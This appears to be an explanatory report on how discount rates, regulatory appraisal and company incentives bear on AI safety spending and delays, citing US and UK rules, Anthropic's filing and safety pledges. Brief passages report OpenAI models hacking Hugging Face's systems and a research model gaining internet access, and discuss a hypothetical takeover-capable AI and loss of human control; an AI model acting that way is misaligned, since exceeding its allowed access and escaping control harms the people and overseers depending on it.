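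The same equations also apply to humanity as a whole, including future people. If births replace deaths, ordinary mortality is no longer a reason to hurry. The remaining reasons are the risk of extinction from other causes and the postponement of a better life. Suppose the background risk of extinction is 0.1% a year before the launch and 0.01% after it, life is twice as good afterwards, and AI risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year. The best delay is then about 30 years at a zero discount rate, 10 years at 1.5%, 5 years at 3% and less than 2 years at 5%. If only existing people count, with the same risk and the same improvement in life, the best delay is about six months at a zero rate and none at the other three.

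So once future people count, patience is a strong reason to wait. Thirty years is short compared with a future that could last thousands of years, and waiting that long greatly improves the chance of having that future. This agrees with Bostrom's own conclusion in 2003 that even very long delays can be worthwhile from an impartial point of view if they reduce existential risk. The calculation assumes that safety keeps improving by a tenth a year for three decades and that the delay creates no new dangers. If safety stopped improving after five years, there would be little reason to wait longer.

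A second objection is that Bostrom counts only the length and quality of lives, while people also want their children to do well and the world to go on. Bostrom replies that concern for family can favour either a later or an earlier launch. Grandparents may accept a later one for their grandchildren's sake, but the grandchildren may want an earlier one to save their grandparents. This is a fair answer for living relatives, but it doesn't cover the wish that humanity should continue, which he leaves for a separate analysis.

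### Could concern for a vast future lead people to accept extinction?

Low discount rates are usually thought to favour caution about extinction. But in *Suicidal Compassion*, Hendrycks (2026) warns that giving enormous weight to the distant future can be dangerous if that future need not contain people. Some utilitarians, who judge actions by the total wellbeing they produce, think that AI systems could be conscious and could one day enjoy far more wellbeing than humanity ever will. Hendrycks fears that people at AI companies who hold such views would accept some risk of human extinction to make that future possible. He cites an estimate by the researcher Andrew Critch that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they expect AI to be morally superior.

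Hendrycks concedes that perhaps none of the people he names would endorse extinction, but he worries about what they would do if they had to choose. In his example, the public votes to keep AI under human control, but utilitarians inside a company consider releasing an AI that could take over because they think the vote will reduce future wellbeing too much.

Commenters on the forum page *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA’s* make several good points. One says that effective altruists, whose philanthropic movement has ties to many of these people, worry about human extinction almost obsessively. Utilitarians may also doubt that AI systems can have wellbeing, or fear that it would be negative. Even someone who wanted a universe full of happy AI would first have to solve the alignment problem, because a misaligned superintelligence would pursue its own goals, which need not include anyone's wellbeing.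 Another commenter objects that Hendrycks assumes impartiality must be wrong because it leads to conclusions he dislikes.

The argument about alignment is the most important of these, and a low discount rate strengthens it. Someone who gives full weight to wellbeing in a million years loses almost nothing by waiting thirty years to make sure the AI is safe, whichever beings end up benefiting. Building sooner makes more sense for people who have high discount rates or hope to live long enough to benefit themselves.

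But this reply works only if waiting just delays the vast future, and in Hendrycks's example the vote might prevent it permanently. A utilitarian with a zero discount rate could then think that even a small increase in the chance of that future outweighs the lives of everyone on Earth, and patience would give no reason to hold back. The example shows that a low discount rate protects humanity only if the future being valued has people in it. It is uncertain whether anyone at an AI company would act on such a calculation, and Critch's figure is one researcher's estimate of people's attitudes, not evidence of how they would act.

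## Which discount rates do governments use, and how do they bear on AI rules?

In both the United States and Britain, a central office publishes the discount rate that departments must use when they propose a rule or a spending programme.

### The American rates of 3% and 7%

In the United States, the president's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) uses a document called Circular A-4 to tell agencies how to weigh the costs and benefits of major regulations. The 2003 version requires two calculations, one with a discount rate of 3% a year and one with 7%, because the cost of a rule can fall on consumption or on investment.

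The 3% rate measures how people trade consumption now against consumption later. OMB estimated it from after-inflation returns on long-term government bonds over about thirty years. It suits a rule whose costs fall on consumers, such as when an AI company raises subscription prices to pay for safety testing.

The 7% rate is the average pre-tax return on private capital, and it suits a rule whose costs displace investment. Suppose safety testing costs a company $100 million that it would otherwise have invested at 7%, reinvesting the returns. Thirty years later, the economy has lost $761 million. At a 3% return, the loss would be $243 million. If the testing prevented $500 million of damage in thirty years and had no other benefit, it would pass a cost-benefit test at 3% and fail at 7%.

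The 7% rate is a doubtful measure of the return investors require for waiting, because part of it compensates them for risk. Investors expect a higher return from a venture that may fail, no matter when it pays off. Freeman and Groom calculated that a British public project should earn about 3.9% if market returns set the rate. They added a risk premium of 1.9% to a safe return of 2%. They reduced the premium from the roughly 5% for holding shares because a typical public project carries less than half as much risk as shares do and the government faces fewer costs, including taxes, than a private investor.

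In November 2023 the Biden administration replaced both rates with 2%, because bond returns had fallen since 2003, and set still lower rates for effects far in the future. When a rule displaced investment, agencies were now to adjust its cost instead of raising the discount rate. For example, if each displaced dollar counts as $1.20, the $100 million of testing counts as $120 million. Preventing $500 million of damage in thirty years is worth $276 million at 2%, so the testing passes easily.

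That version lasted little more than a year before President Trump's Executive Order 14192, signed on 31 January 2025, revoked it and brought back the 2003 circular. The 7% rate that Shulman and Thornley used as a deliberately harsh test is therefore official practice again. The 2003 circular lets agencies add a calculation at a lower rate when a rule affects future generations, but they must still report the results at 3% and 7%.

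### Regulatory accounts that leave out benefits

Executive Order 14192 also created a budget for regulation. An agency that issues a new rule must identify at least ten existing ones to repeal, and the savings must offset the new costs. *Accounting Methods under Executive Order 14192*, from the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the part of OMB that reviews regulations, requires agencies to discount these sums at 7% and to assume that a rule lasts forever unless they have a specific reason to think otherwise. A rule that costs $200 million a year therefore has a present cost of $2.9 billion. Delaying another requirement by a year, which saves $200 million once, counts as a saving of only $14 million a year, the interest that $200 million would earn at 7%.

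OIRA uses a single discount rate for simplicity. It argues that the choice of rate matters less when an agency weighs the cost of one rule against the savings from repealing another than when it analyzes one rule alone. A single rule's benefits never come much before its costs, so a higher rate can only count against it. When an agency compares two rules, either the cost or the savings may come first, so a higher rate can count for or against the new rule.

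The discount rate also determines how large a temporary saving must be to offset a permanent cost. To offset a rule that costs $200 million a year forever, an agency needs one-off savings of $2.9 billion at a 7% discount rate, or $6.7 billion at 3%. So a high rate makes a permanent AI safety rule easier to offset with temporary savings, which is the opposite of its usual effect.

In another respect, the accounts are much less favourable to safety rules, because they compare costs with cost savings and count prevented harm as neither. A rule that averted a trillion-dollar AI disaster would appear only as its compliance cost. Postponing the rule would even look like an improvement, because OIRA discounts everything to 2024. An annual cost of $200 million is recorded as $163 million if the rule starts in 2027, and the accounts omit any damage done in the meantime.

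Agencies still analyse the benefits of each major rule separately under an older executive order, using discount rates of both 3% and 7%. But an agency that must stay within a cost budget has a reason to prefer a cheap rule to an expensive one that would do much more good.

### What the British 3.5% contained

British government departments have to follow HM Treasury's manual, *The Green Book* (2013, last updated on 28 October 2026), when they propose significant public spending, and should also use it to appraise regulations. The same discount rate would therefore apply to a grant for AI safety research and to a law requiring companies to test their models.

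Until autumn 2026 that rate was 3.5%, including a 1-percentage-point allowance for catastrophic and systemic risk. The allowance reduced the weight of a benefit thirty years away by a quarter, from 0.48 to 0.36.

HM Treasury described this 1% as covering unpredictable risks that an appraisal normally leaves out, such as natural disasters not directly connected to the project. The 1% also included a small premium because the benefits of public projects tend to rise and fall with people's incomes. Freeman and Groom objected in a think piece on appraisal that the allowance mixed very different risks, including the end of society, a collapse in consumption and the failure of the project itself. Nobody had specified how much of the 1% each accounted for. Extinction can't account for all of it, since a yearly risk of 1% would give humanity a 63% chance of dying out within a century, far above Ord's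 estimate of one in six for all existential catastrophes.

According to HM Treasury, a high allowance for catastrophic risk means that society should consume relatively more in the near term, because bad shocks are coming. This is poor advice for pandemic preparation, because an official who appraised a pandemic programme at 3.5% was reducing its benefits to account for a possible catastrophe, even though the programme would be most useful in a catastrophe.

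The official discount rate fell in steps for distant effects, to 3% after thirty years and 2.5% after seventy-five. If a calculation ran beyond fifty years, officials also had to repeat it with pure time preference removed and explain the difference. HM Treasury adopted this check after Stern concluded in his review of climate change that pure time preference could not ethically justify large, irreversible transfers of wealth from the future to the present.

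### Why disaster risk lowers the proposed rate

In their June 2026 review for the Treasury, Freeman and Groom re-estimated the discount rate from its components. They lowered expected growth from 2% to 1.5%, since the old figure reflected growth in the second half of the twentieth century. They raised η, which measures how fast extra consumption loses its value, from 1 to 1.25, and left pure time preference at 0.5%. These values give a rate of 2.375%. They then subtracted half a percentage point for the risk of rare economic disasters, which left 1.875%, and settled on 2% after checking the result against other evidence.

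This 2% rate is for benefits that are certain. Most projects are riskier, so the review adds 1 percentage point and recommends 3%. For social insurance projects, whose benefits come mainly in a crisis, it subtracts 0.5 points from the 2% and recommends 1.5%.

Disaster risk raised the old rate but lowers the new one because the two rates are based on different kinds of disaster. The old allowance was partly for events that would stop the benefit from arriving or leave nobody to receive it. In the review, people survive the disaster but are poorer, so an extra pound is worth more to them than usual.

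Suppose there is a 5% chance that, in some future year, a disaster halves everyone's income. With η at 1.25, an extra pound during the disaster is worth 2.4 times as much as in normal times. The three investments below each pay £100 on average. The last column gives the value of that £100 in normal-times pounds, before any discounting for delay.

| Investment | Pays in normal times | Pays in the disaster | Value of the average payment |
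|---|---|---|---|
| Road that nobody uses in a slump | £105 | nothing | £100 |
| Perfectly safe savings | £100 | £100 | £107 |
| Stockpile of emergency medicine | nothing | £2,000 | £238 |

The savings are worth more than their average payment because they still pay out in the disaster. People who fear hard times therefore save more, which lowers the return on safe assets. This is the reason for the half-point cut in the 2% rate. The road's benefits come only when people need the money least, so it should be discounted at a higher rate than the savings, and the stockpile at a lower one.

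The next table shows how much weight the official and proposed rates give to a later benefit. The British rates fall for more distant years, so the last column uses the full schedules.

| Rate | 10 years | 30 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, 7% | 0.51 | 0.13 | 0.001 |
| US, 3% | 0.74 | 0.41 | 0.05 |
| UK before the change, 3.5% falling to 2.5% | 0.71 | 0.36 | 0.05 |
| UK review, standard projects, 3% falling to 2.25% | 0.74 | 0.41 | 0.08 |
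| UK review, social insurance, 1.5% falling to 0.75% | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.34 |

A British department could justify spending up to £36 million today to secure a benefit of £100 million in thirty years under the old rate, and up to £64 million under the social insurance rate. Ten years is the more relevant horizon for many AI risks, and over that period the move from 3.5% to 3% raises the spending limit by only 5%.

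Under the review, departments would also stop repeating calculations at different discount rates. They would instead publish the undiscounted costs and benefits for each period, so that people could argue openly about fairness between generations. There would be no standard rate beyond 125 years.

### What the Treasury accepted

The Treasury announced in September that it would cut the rate to 3%, as Parashuraman reported for Reuters, and ministers confirmed the change in the October Budget. They accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and another five in part, according to the University of York, where Freeman works. They also promised to review the rate every five years.

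The cut applies to the headline rate and doesn't by itself commit the Treasury to 1.5% for social insurance. The 1.5% rate is best treated as the reviewers' proposal.

### Would AI safety programmes count as social insurance?

Freeman and Groom do not discuss AI, so any answer is an inference from their test. To qualify, a programme must be designed to reduce severe risks to society as a whole, and its benefits must be greatest during acute economic decline. The department must also persuade the Treasury to make an exception.

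Some AI safety programmes would probably pass. A backup payment system that kept shops open after an AI-driven cyberattack would bring little benefit except in a terrible year. Screening synthetic DNA orders to stop someone from making a pathogen with AI's help is already close to pandemic preparedness.

Research that makes everyday AI products more reliable would probably fail the test. Its benefits come in normal times and are largest when businesses are using a lot of AI, which may well be when the economy is booming, so the standard 3% rate looks right for it.

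Preventing a disaster is harder to classify. If prevention works, the economic decline never happens, and people are not poor when they receive the benefit. In the example above, the first pound of loss prevented is worth 2.4 normal pounds, because it goes to people who would have had half their usual income. The last pound is worth one normal pound, because incomes are then back to normal. The average over the whole loss is about 1.5, so prevention still deserves part of the insurance premium. The review also counts measures to avert large terrorist attacks as social insurance, which suggests that prevention would qualify.

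Human extinction doesn't fit the test, because nobody would be left to benefit more from an extra pound. This removes the argument for a specially low rate without weakening the argument for prevention, which rests on the lives that would be lost. For the largest and most complex projects, the review recommends "explicit welfare analysis", in which officials compare people's wellbeing with and without the project instead of applying a standard rate. This is partly because such projects may change the economy's growth rate, which advanced AI might also do. In *Shaping the future under uncertainty*, the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries (IFoA) likewise questions whether methods designed for small decisions are adequate for projects meant to transform society.

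Even for programmes that qualify, a lower annual rate is a poor way to value insurance against a danger in the next few years. Moving from 3% to 1.5% raises the value of a benefit five years away by only 8%, yet a pound received during a disaster that halves incomes is worth 2.4 pounds in normal times, whichever year the disaster strikes. An annual adjustment makes sense when a disaster is equally likely in any year, because the chance that one has happened grows with time, but many people expect the danger from AI to be concentrated in a short period.

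Freeman and Groom acknowledge that one could instead adjust the benefits for risk and then discount them at the safe rate. If the possible disaster in the example is five years away, the stockpile of medicine is worth £93 under the social insurance rate. Valuing each pound by how much people would need it, and then discounting at 2%, gives £215. For AI safety, adjusting the benefits seems clearly better, although it requires estimating how bad the disaster would be.

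### Harms that cannot be undone

The review's section on the environment also recommends a method called real options over standard discounting for irreversible outcomes, "such as extinction or lock-in". The method counts the value of being able to wait and learn more before choosing. "Extinction" here may refer to species, but the recommendation could matter for AI because the method applies to any decision that cannot be reversed.

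For example, suppose a regulator is deciding whether to allow the release of a powerful AI model. There is an 80% chance that the model is safe and would bring £100 billion of benefits, and a 20% chance that it would do £300 billion of permanent damage. Releasing it now is worth £20 billion on average, so the release passes a simple cost-benefit test. But if a year of testing would reveal whether the model is safe, the regulator could wait and allow the release only if it is. That option is worth £80 billion on average a year from now, which is £78 billion today at a 3% discount rate and £75 billion at 7%, so waiting is better at both rates and at any other rate below 300%.

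Real tests are much less reliable than the one assumed here, and the calculation leaves out what rivals might do during the year. Still, it shows that an appraisal that only compares releasing a model with never releasing it can support immediate release even when a short delay would be much better. The official discount rate would hardly affect the result.

### What appraisals of AI rules have counted

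When the European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, it estimated that by 2025 compliance would cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system worth €170,000, and that checking compliance could cost another €3,000 to €7,500. Because these are costs per system at a single date, no discount rate affects them. The Commission described the benefits, mainly better protection of safety and fundamental rights, without giving them a comparable value in euros, and it put no value on catastrophic harm. Legislators added the final Act's duties for the most powerful general-purpose models after the proposal, during later negotiations.

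California's privacy regulator looked about a decade ahead when it assessed its rules on automated decision-making, which cover software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. The rules were part of a package that also required cybersecurity audits. The benefit the regulator could express in dollars came from preventing cybercrime, and the assessment did not cover an AI catastrophe.

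Some measures never go through this kind of appraisal. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers of the largest models to report the results of their safety tests to the government. American agencies have to weigh the costs and benefits of major regulations, but a president doesn't have to for an executive order. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

A calculation that leaves out catastrophe values that harm at zero, so the choice of discount rate makes no difference to it. Officials have understandable reasons for leaving it out. A rule about hiring software has little to do with catastrophe, and where a rule might reduce the risk, officials have no agreed probability to use.

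Suppose a testing rule costs £200 million now and soon prevents £150 million of ordinary harm, such as fraud. It fails the cost-benefit test at every discount rate. Now suppose it also lowers the chance of a £1 trillion disaster in ten years by one in 10,000, which prevents £100 million of damage on average. That adds £86 million to the benefits at 1.5%, £74 million at 3% and £51 million at 7%. The rule now passes at all three rates, though only just at 7%.

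The period an appraisal covers can have the same effect. British departments usually appraise a regulation over ten years. If a rule cost £20 million a year for ever and prevented £60 million of expected harm a year from the eleventh year, a ten-year appraisal at 3% would show a cost of £171 million and no benefit. Without the cut-off, the cost would be £667 million and the benefit about £1.5 billion. OIRA avoids this error in its accounts by assuming that rules last for ever, but it applies that assumption only to costs.

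Officials can include a catastrophe in their analysis without claiming to know its probability. The 2003 version of Circular A-4 recommends a break-even calculation when an important benefit is hard to express in money. In the testing-rule example, costs exceed ordinary benefits by £50 million. The rule is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of the £1 trillion disaster by more than about one in 17,000 at a 1.5% discount rate, one in 15,000 at 3%, or one in 10,000 at 7%. These thresholds are close together, so officials who disagree about the discount rate may still agree about the rule.

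## How do AI companies weigh later harm against present gain?

No AI company seems to have published a discount rate for its safety decisions. The closest thing to an account of the trade-off is the registration statement Anthropic filed in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*, which relied on Reuters' reading of an earlier draft, reports that Anthropic did not disclose its spending on safety research and described the returns on it as unclear. So outsiders have to use investors' requirements, companies' statements to investors and companies' actions to infer how companies weigh later harm.

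### What investors require

Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, put Anthropic's cost of capital at 9.74% when he valued the company in October. The median for American companies was 9.16%, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Many of his readers thought 9.74% was too low. NDTV Profit's *'You Are Not Entitled To...'* summarises his reply, in which he pointed out that investors could expect only about 9% a year from American shares in general, making 12% or 15% hard to justify for an average company. He said critics who feared that Anthropic would fail should raise his 10% probability of failure rather than the discount rate.

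These returns include inflation. If prices rise by 2.5% a year, a 9.74% return is about 7% after inflation, the same as the higher of the two official American rates. At 7%, a harm five years away keeps 71% of its weight, so the cost of capital alone gives a company little reason to ignore harm in the next few years.

The cost of capital also reflects almost none of the risk of extinction. The blogger thezvi notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic's junior debt yields about 8.5% and that its shares and bonds would perform identically if AI killed everyone. Shares in a supermarket chain would perform the same way. An investor therefore has no financial reason to demand a higher return from a company that might cause extinction.

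Outside shareholders can do little by voting to make Anthropic put more weight on present gain. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that the founders collectively control 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) concludes that public shareholders will have no voice in how the company is run. The financial pressure comes from its $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, mostly for computing. Of that, $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027, slightly more than four times its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic has enough cash to pay next year's bills, but its ability to pay later ones depends on growth.

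Those commitments also show that Anthropic is patient about gains, since many of them run until 2045. Gan infers from the filing that the company sells less computing power than its customers would buy because it reserves some for research that will bring gains later. A very impatient company would sell that computing power now. A discount rate alone can't explain why a company would invest heavily for revenue in 2036 but neglect the risk of a disaster in 2031.

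### A company can't lose more than it owns

Suppose that an AI system will do $10 trillion of harm in five years. The company that built it has assets of $1 trillion and would lose all of them. It discounts at 12%, which is high by Damodaran's reckoning, and society discounts at 2%. The present values of the two losses are

Society: $10 trillion / 1.02^5 = $9.06 trillion

Company: $1 trillion / 1.12^5 = $0.57 trillion

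The company counts about 6% of the social loss. The cap on its losses reduces the share it counts by a factor of 10, and its higher discount rate reduces it further by a factor of only 1.6. If the company adopted society's 2% discount rate, it would still count only 10% of the loss.

The table shows how much of the social loss the company counts at other discount rates, for a harm it could pay for in full and for one further in the future. Society discounts at 2% in every case.

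| Company's discount rate | $10 trillion in 5 years | $100 billion in 5 years | $10 trillion in 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | 100% | 10% |
| 7% | 8% | 79% | 2.4% |
| 12% | 6% | 63% | 0.6% |
| 20% | 4% | 44% | 0.08% |

If the company discounts at 12% and society at 2%, discounting matters more than the cap only when the harm is more than about 25 years away. For a $100 billion harm, the cap has almost no effect, so the company and society weigh the harm differently only because of their discount rates.

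The cap on the company's losses can lead it to refuse worthwhile safety work whatever its discount rate. Suppose the disaster has a 1% chance of happening, and $10 billion of safety work would halve that chance. The work would be worth $45 billion to society but only $2.8 billion to the company at its 12% discount rate. Even without discounting, it would be worth only $5 billion to the company, which would therefore refuse. The cap also removes any financial reason for the company to make a very large disaster smaller. An emergency shutdown system that limited the damage to $2 trillion would be worth $72 billion to society but nothing to the company, which would lose its $1 trillion either way.

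Shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth, but there is no similar limit on their gains. Damodaran values Anthropic's shares at $4.04 trillion in his best case and minus $373 billion in his worst. In the worst case, lenders and suppliers would bear the $373 billion loss. This difference explains, much better than impatience does, why a company might take later profits more seriously than later disasters.

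A trillion dollars is a realistic size for the example. Soon after Anthropic listed, its market value fell 8.5% in a day to $1.61 trillion, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic stock slides 8.5%, but is its AI risk warning the reason?*. A disaster could wipe out most of that value before any court awarded damages, so victims would probably recover far less.

The calculation assumes that a company's managers care only about its money. But they and their families would also suffer in a catastrophe, and Anthropic is a public benefit corporation whose stated purpose includes the long-term benefit of humanity. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* shows that the company's filing describes even very serious incidents in terms of how they "could adversely affect our business". That part of a filing is meant to tell investors how they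 might lose money, though, so it is poor evidence of what the managers value.

### The chance of being overtaken

A company has less to lose in five years if a rival may have overtaken it by then. Suppose that there is a 10% chance each year of this happening, and that it would destroy the company's whole value. The weight of a loss t years away is then

(0.9/1.12)^t

This is the same as discounting at 24% a year. A 40% yearly chance of losing a quarter of the company's value has the same effect. In the example, the company would count a little under 4% of the social loss instead of 6%.

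So competition matters much less than the cap when it is treated as a discount. It matters more as a direct cost of being careful. Suppose a six-month pause would lower the chance of the $10 trillion disaster by one percentage point, but raise the chance of losing a quarter of the company's value to a rival by ten points. Ignoring postponed profits, the pause is worth $5.7 billion to the company and costs it $25 billion. Society gains about $91 billion, unless the rival that takes the lead is just as likely to cause the disaster. Adding a fixed number to the discount rate leaves out this direct cost, because the company's chance of being overtaken depends on how cautious it is.

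Anthropic told investors that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors", according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Yeni Şafak also reports that models less than six months old brought in over 80% of the previous quarter's revenue. Companies seem to lose the lead often but rarely fail because of it. When OpenAI gained market share in the third quarter, Anthropic's quarterly growth fell from 145% to 45%, which is still very fast.

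### Dividing a company's computing power

In Gan's model, a company running at full speed gives 50% of its computing power to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. It takes 18 months to get from AI that can automate coding to AI that outperforms the best human experts. The danger is a permanent loss of human control, and its monthly hazard is

[h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−S)

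F is the level of capability, h is the hazard of spending a month at that level, and k is the hazard of each step to a higher level. S is the stock of safety knowledge. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), where H is the total hazard over the whole period.

A regulator can take computing power for safety research from customers or from capability research. In the main case it comes from customers, who lose 11.5% of the services they would have received during the 18 months, or about two months' worth. Giving safety research a constant 15% of the computing power lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 58%. Giving it more than a third at the start and returning to 5% halfway up the capability scale lowers the probability to 51%, with the same loss of services. Early research does more good because it lowers the hazard in every later month. The front-loaded plan cuts the cumulative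 hazard, H, by about half in both the main case and the milder one, where the probability of catastrophe falls from 25% to 14%.

Only the value of customer services is discounted, at 3% a year. The regulator treats a catastrophe in month 17 as just as bad as one in month 2. Even for services, the discount rate hardly matters because computing power doubles every six months. If services receive a constant share of that power, their value grows by 5.5% a month after discounting, and would still grow by 4.1% a month at a discount rate of 20% a year. Gan's condition for spending more on safety early, relative to customers, holds at any discount rate up to about 69% a year. A company that discounted the catastrophe itself at 12% a year would reduce its weight by at most 16% over 18 months.

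The model can't show what a company would choose, because the company in it has no aims of its own and obeys the regulator. A twelve-month limit on delays represents a rival, but the rival never reacts. Gan set the assumed effectiveness of safety research so that a twelve-month pause at the start would lower the risk from 75% to 40%.

Under Gan's assumptions, if capability research uses more than 64% of the computing power, the extra for safety should come from that research rather than from serving customers. According to Anthropic's accounts, at least 73% of its computing costs in the first half of 2026 were for uses other than serving paying customers, though that share includes free users and some safety work. Gan concludes that Anthropic should slow its capability research. Competition makes slowing down more damaging to the company.

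### Promises that companies changed

Discounting the future at a constant rate, however high, doesn't lead a company to cancel safety work that it sincerely planned. A broken promise therefore suggests another cause, such as new information, stronger competition, present bias or a promise that nobody took very seriously.

In July 2023 OpenAI pledged that over the next four years it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to aligning superintelligence with human intentions. Less than a year later it disbanded the team doing this work. About six people familiar with the team told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI never provided the 20% and that its leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. A later Fortune (2024) article reported that Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, said when he resigned that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI has since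 said the pledge was to AI safety in general, not to that team.

The terms were also vague. One person told reporters that OpenAI never made clear whether it meant 20% or 5% in each of the four years, according to Quartz. If a company's computing power quadruples in a year, 5% of the original amount becomes only about 1% of the new total.

None of these accounts suggests that OpenAI had learned that alignment needed less computing power than it had thought. Present bias would fit, since OpenAI promised the computing power for later use, then refused requests for it when products could use it immediately. Competition for customers or a change in the leaders' priorities would also fit. An outsider can't tell which of these explanations is right, but a steady preference for the present is less likely than any of them, unless the pledge was only for show.

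Anthropic gave much fuller reasons for its own change. Its Responsible Scaling Policy had committed it to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. In February 2026 the company removed that commitment. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons:

- Its danger thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, which no longer showed that the risk was low but didn't show that it was high either. Longer laboratory studies finished only after more powerful models had come out.
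- Governments had acted slowly, and the political climate had turned against regulation.
- The strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company. For example, a RAND report said that the highest level of security against theft by foreign states was "currently not possible".

The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. It replaces some firm commitments with nonbinding public goals and adds risk reports every three to six months. According to Semafor, an executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace (Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*).

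Some of this was new information. When Anthropic wrote the first policy in 2023, it already expected that it couldn't meet the later requirements alone, but it hoped that governments would be helping by then, and they weren't. Their absence lowers the value of pausing alone at any discount rate, so impatience isn't needed to explain the decision. But nothing Anthropic had learned made the possible harm smaller, and a company that just wanted to keep going could have given the same reasons. The old promise was useful because it might bind the company when it had a lot to lose by stopping, and a promise does little to bind the company if it can be rewritten at that point.

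One way to tell whether a company is hurrying out of impatience or fear of rivals is to ask whether it would accept a slowdown that applied to every company. If all companies stopped for six months, none would fall behind, but their profits would still come later. Postponing all future profits by six months costs a company 5.5% of its value at a 12% discount rate and 1% at 2%. An impatient company would therefore still have a strong reason to object, while one worried mainly about rivals would have much less reason to.

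Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for such a slowdown in September 2026. Anthropic also said in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it expects its division of computing power to shift if the industry coordinates. These statements are only moderate evidence that companies favor present gain because of competition rather than impatience. A company can call for a slowdown without giving up much, and a leading company may gain from rules that keep others from catching up.

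OpenAI's pauses in 2026 count against both explanations. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI stopped some of its training after discovering that its models had hacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune reported in August that the pause lasted two weeks. OpenAI paused again from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI did not wait for its rivals to agree before either pause.

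These pauses show that a company can stop on its own, at least briefly. They were cheap compared with the pauses that many safety proposals call for. Delaying all of a $1 trillion company's profits by two weeks would cost it about $4 billion at a 12% annual discount rate, and the August pause affected only part of OpenAI's training. Both pauses followed incidents, so they are good evidence that companies respond to visible danger, but they don't show that a company would give up a year of progress to prevent a disaster that nobody has seen yet.

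### Liability, insurance and minimum safety shares

Making companies pay for the harm they cause works well when they can afford to pay. In the table, a company that is fully liable for $100 billion of damage five years from now counts 63% of the social loss at a 12% discount rate. The 6% figure for the $10 trillion disaster already assumes full liability. Stricter courts couldn't raise it because the company would have nothing more to lose.

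A fee charged when the company takes the risk would avoid this problem. A 1% chance of the $10 trillion disaster has an expected cost of $91 billion today at society's 2% rate. If the company had to pay that now, the $10 billion of safety work that halved the risk would also halve the fee, saving the company $45 billion. The company's own discount rate would no longer matter. The difficulty is agreeing on the probability, since at 0.1% the fee would be only $9 billion.

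Compulsory insurance is a more familiar way to turn a later loss into a present cost. Suppose the company had to buy $500 billion of cover on top of its own assets. If the insurer charged the expected cost, discounted at 2%, halving the 1% risk would lower the premium by about $2.3 billion. Adding the $2.8 billion from protecting its own assets would bring the company's gain to about $5 billion, still only half the cost of the safety work. Insurance also gives the company a reason to reduce the insured part of the risk only if the insurer can tell which safety measures work and charges less for them.

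Insurers can go bankrupt too, so they can't remove the cap completely, and no policy can compensate anyone for extinction. Even ordinary cover may be hard to get. Anthropic warned investors it could be sued over harm caused by its models and might not have adequate insurance, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

A rule that sets a minimum share of resources for safety doesn't depend on a company's discount rate or wealth. If it covers every serious competitor, no company falls behind by following it. Gan cites a 2024 proposal by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues that at least a third of AI research budgets should go to safety and ethical use. Soni reported in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that Anthropic gave about 6% of its research computing power to safety in a sample week in July 2026. The company called this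 figure conservative because, when work helped safety and capability equally, it counted that work as capability work.

That choice of label shows the main weakness of a minimum share: companies could meet it by reclassifying what they already do. More computing power also doesn't produce proportionally more safety. In Gan's model, doubling the safety share from 5% to 10% speeds up safety learning by only about a fifth. OpenAI's pledge shows that a rule has to specify what the percentage is a share of, how long it applies, and who receives it.

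Minimum shares are still the most promising of these measures for the largest disasters, because they require safety work before anything goes wrong and don't depend on agreement about how likely a disaster is. Companies have not yet accepted one. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies agreed to monitoring and independent audits in a White House accord, but the accord reserves no computing power for safety. Auditors would also need better records than they have now. Anthropic told investors that it plans its computing power "on a total basis rather than by individual workload", and its 6% figure relied on best-effort labels for a single week.

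## Should funders of AI safety spend now or save for later?

Philanthropic funders can save their safety money for later, which an AI company racing its rivals can rarely do. Money invested this year may buy more safety work next year, but it will come too late if advanced AI arrives before then.

### The break-even rule

Suppose a dollar buys one unit of safety work today. Write i for the yearly return on investments, q for the yearly growth in what a dollar buys, and h for the chance that AGI arrives within the year and leaves the money with nothing useful to do. A dollar saved for a year buys (1 + i)(1 + q) units, but only with probability 1 − h. So saving wins only if

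(1 + i) × (1 − h) × (1 + q) > 1

If savings earn 7% a year and AGI has a 15% chance of arriving each year, a dollar saved for a year leaves an expected $0.91 to spend before AGI (1.07 × 0.85). Saving is then better than spending now only if a dollar will buy at least 10% more safety next year than it does today.

This rule has no discount rate. That is correct if everyone knows when AGI will arrive, because research bought in 2027 and research bought in 2028 would then help at the same time. When the date is uncertain, research done now would also help if AGI arrived within the coming year, and a funder who discounts gives early arrivals more weight than late ones. Suppose h is the same every year and a unit of research is worth A to a funder who already has it. A unit bought next year will be worth A then, which is (1 − h)A/(1 + r) today at a discount rate of r. The funder should therefore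 divide the left side of the rule by 1 + r.

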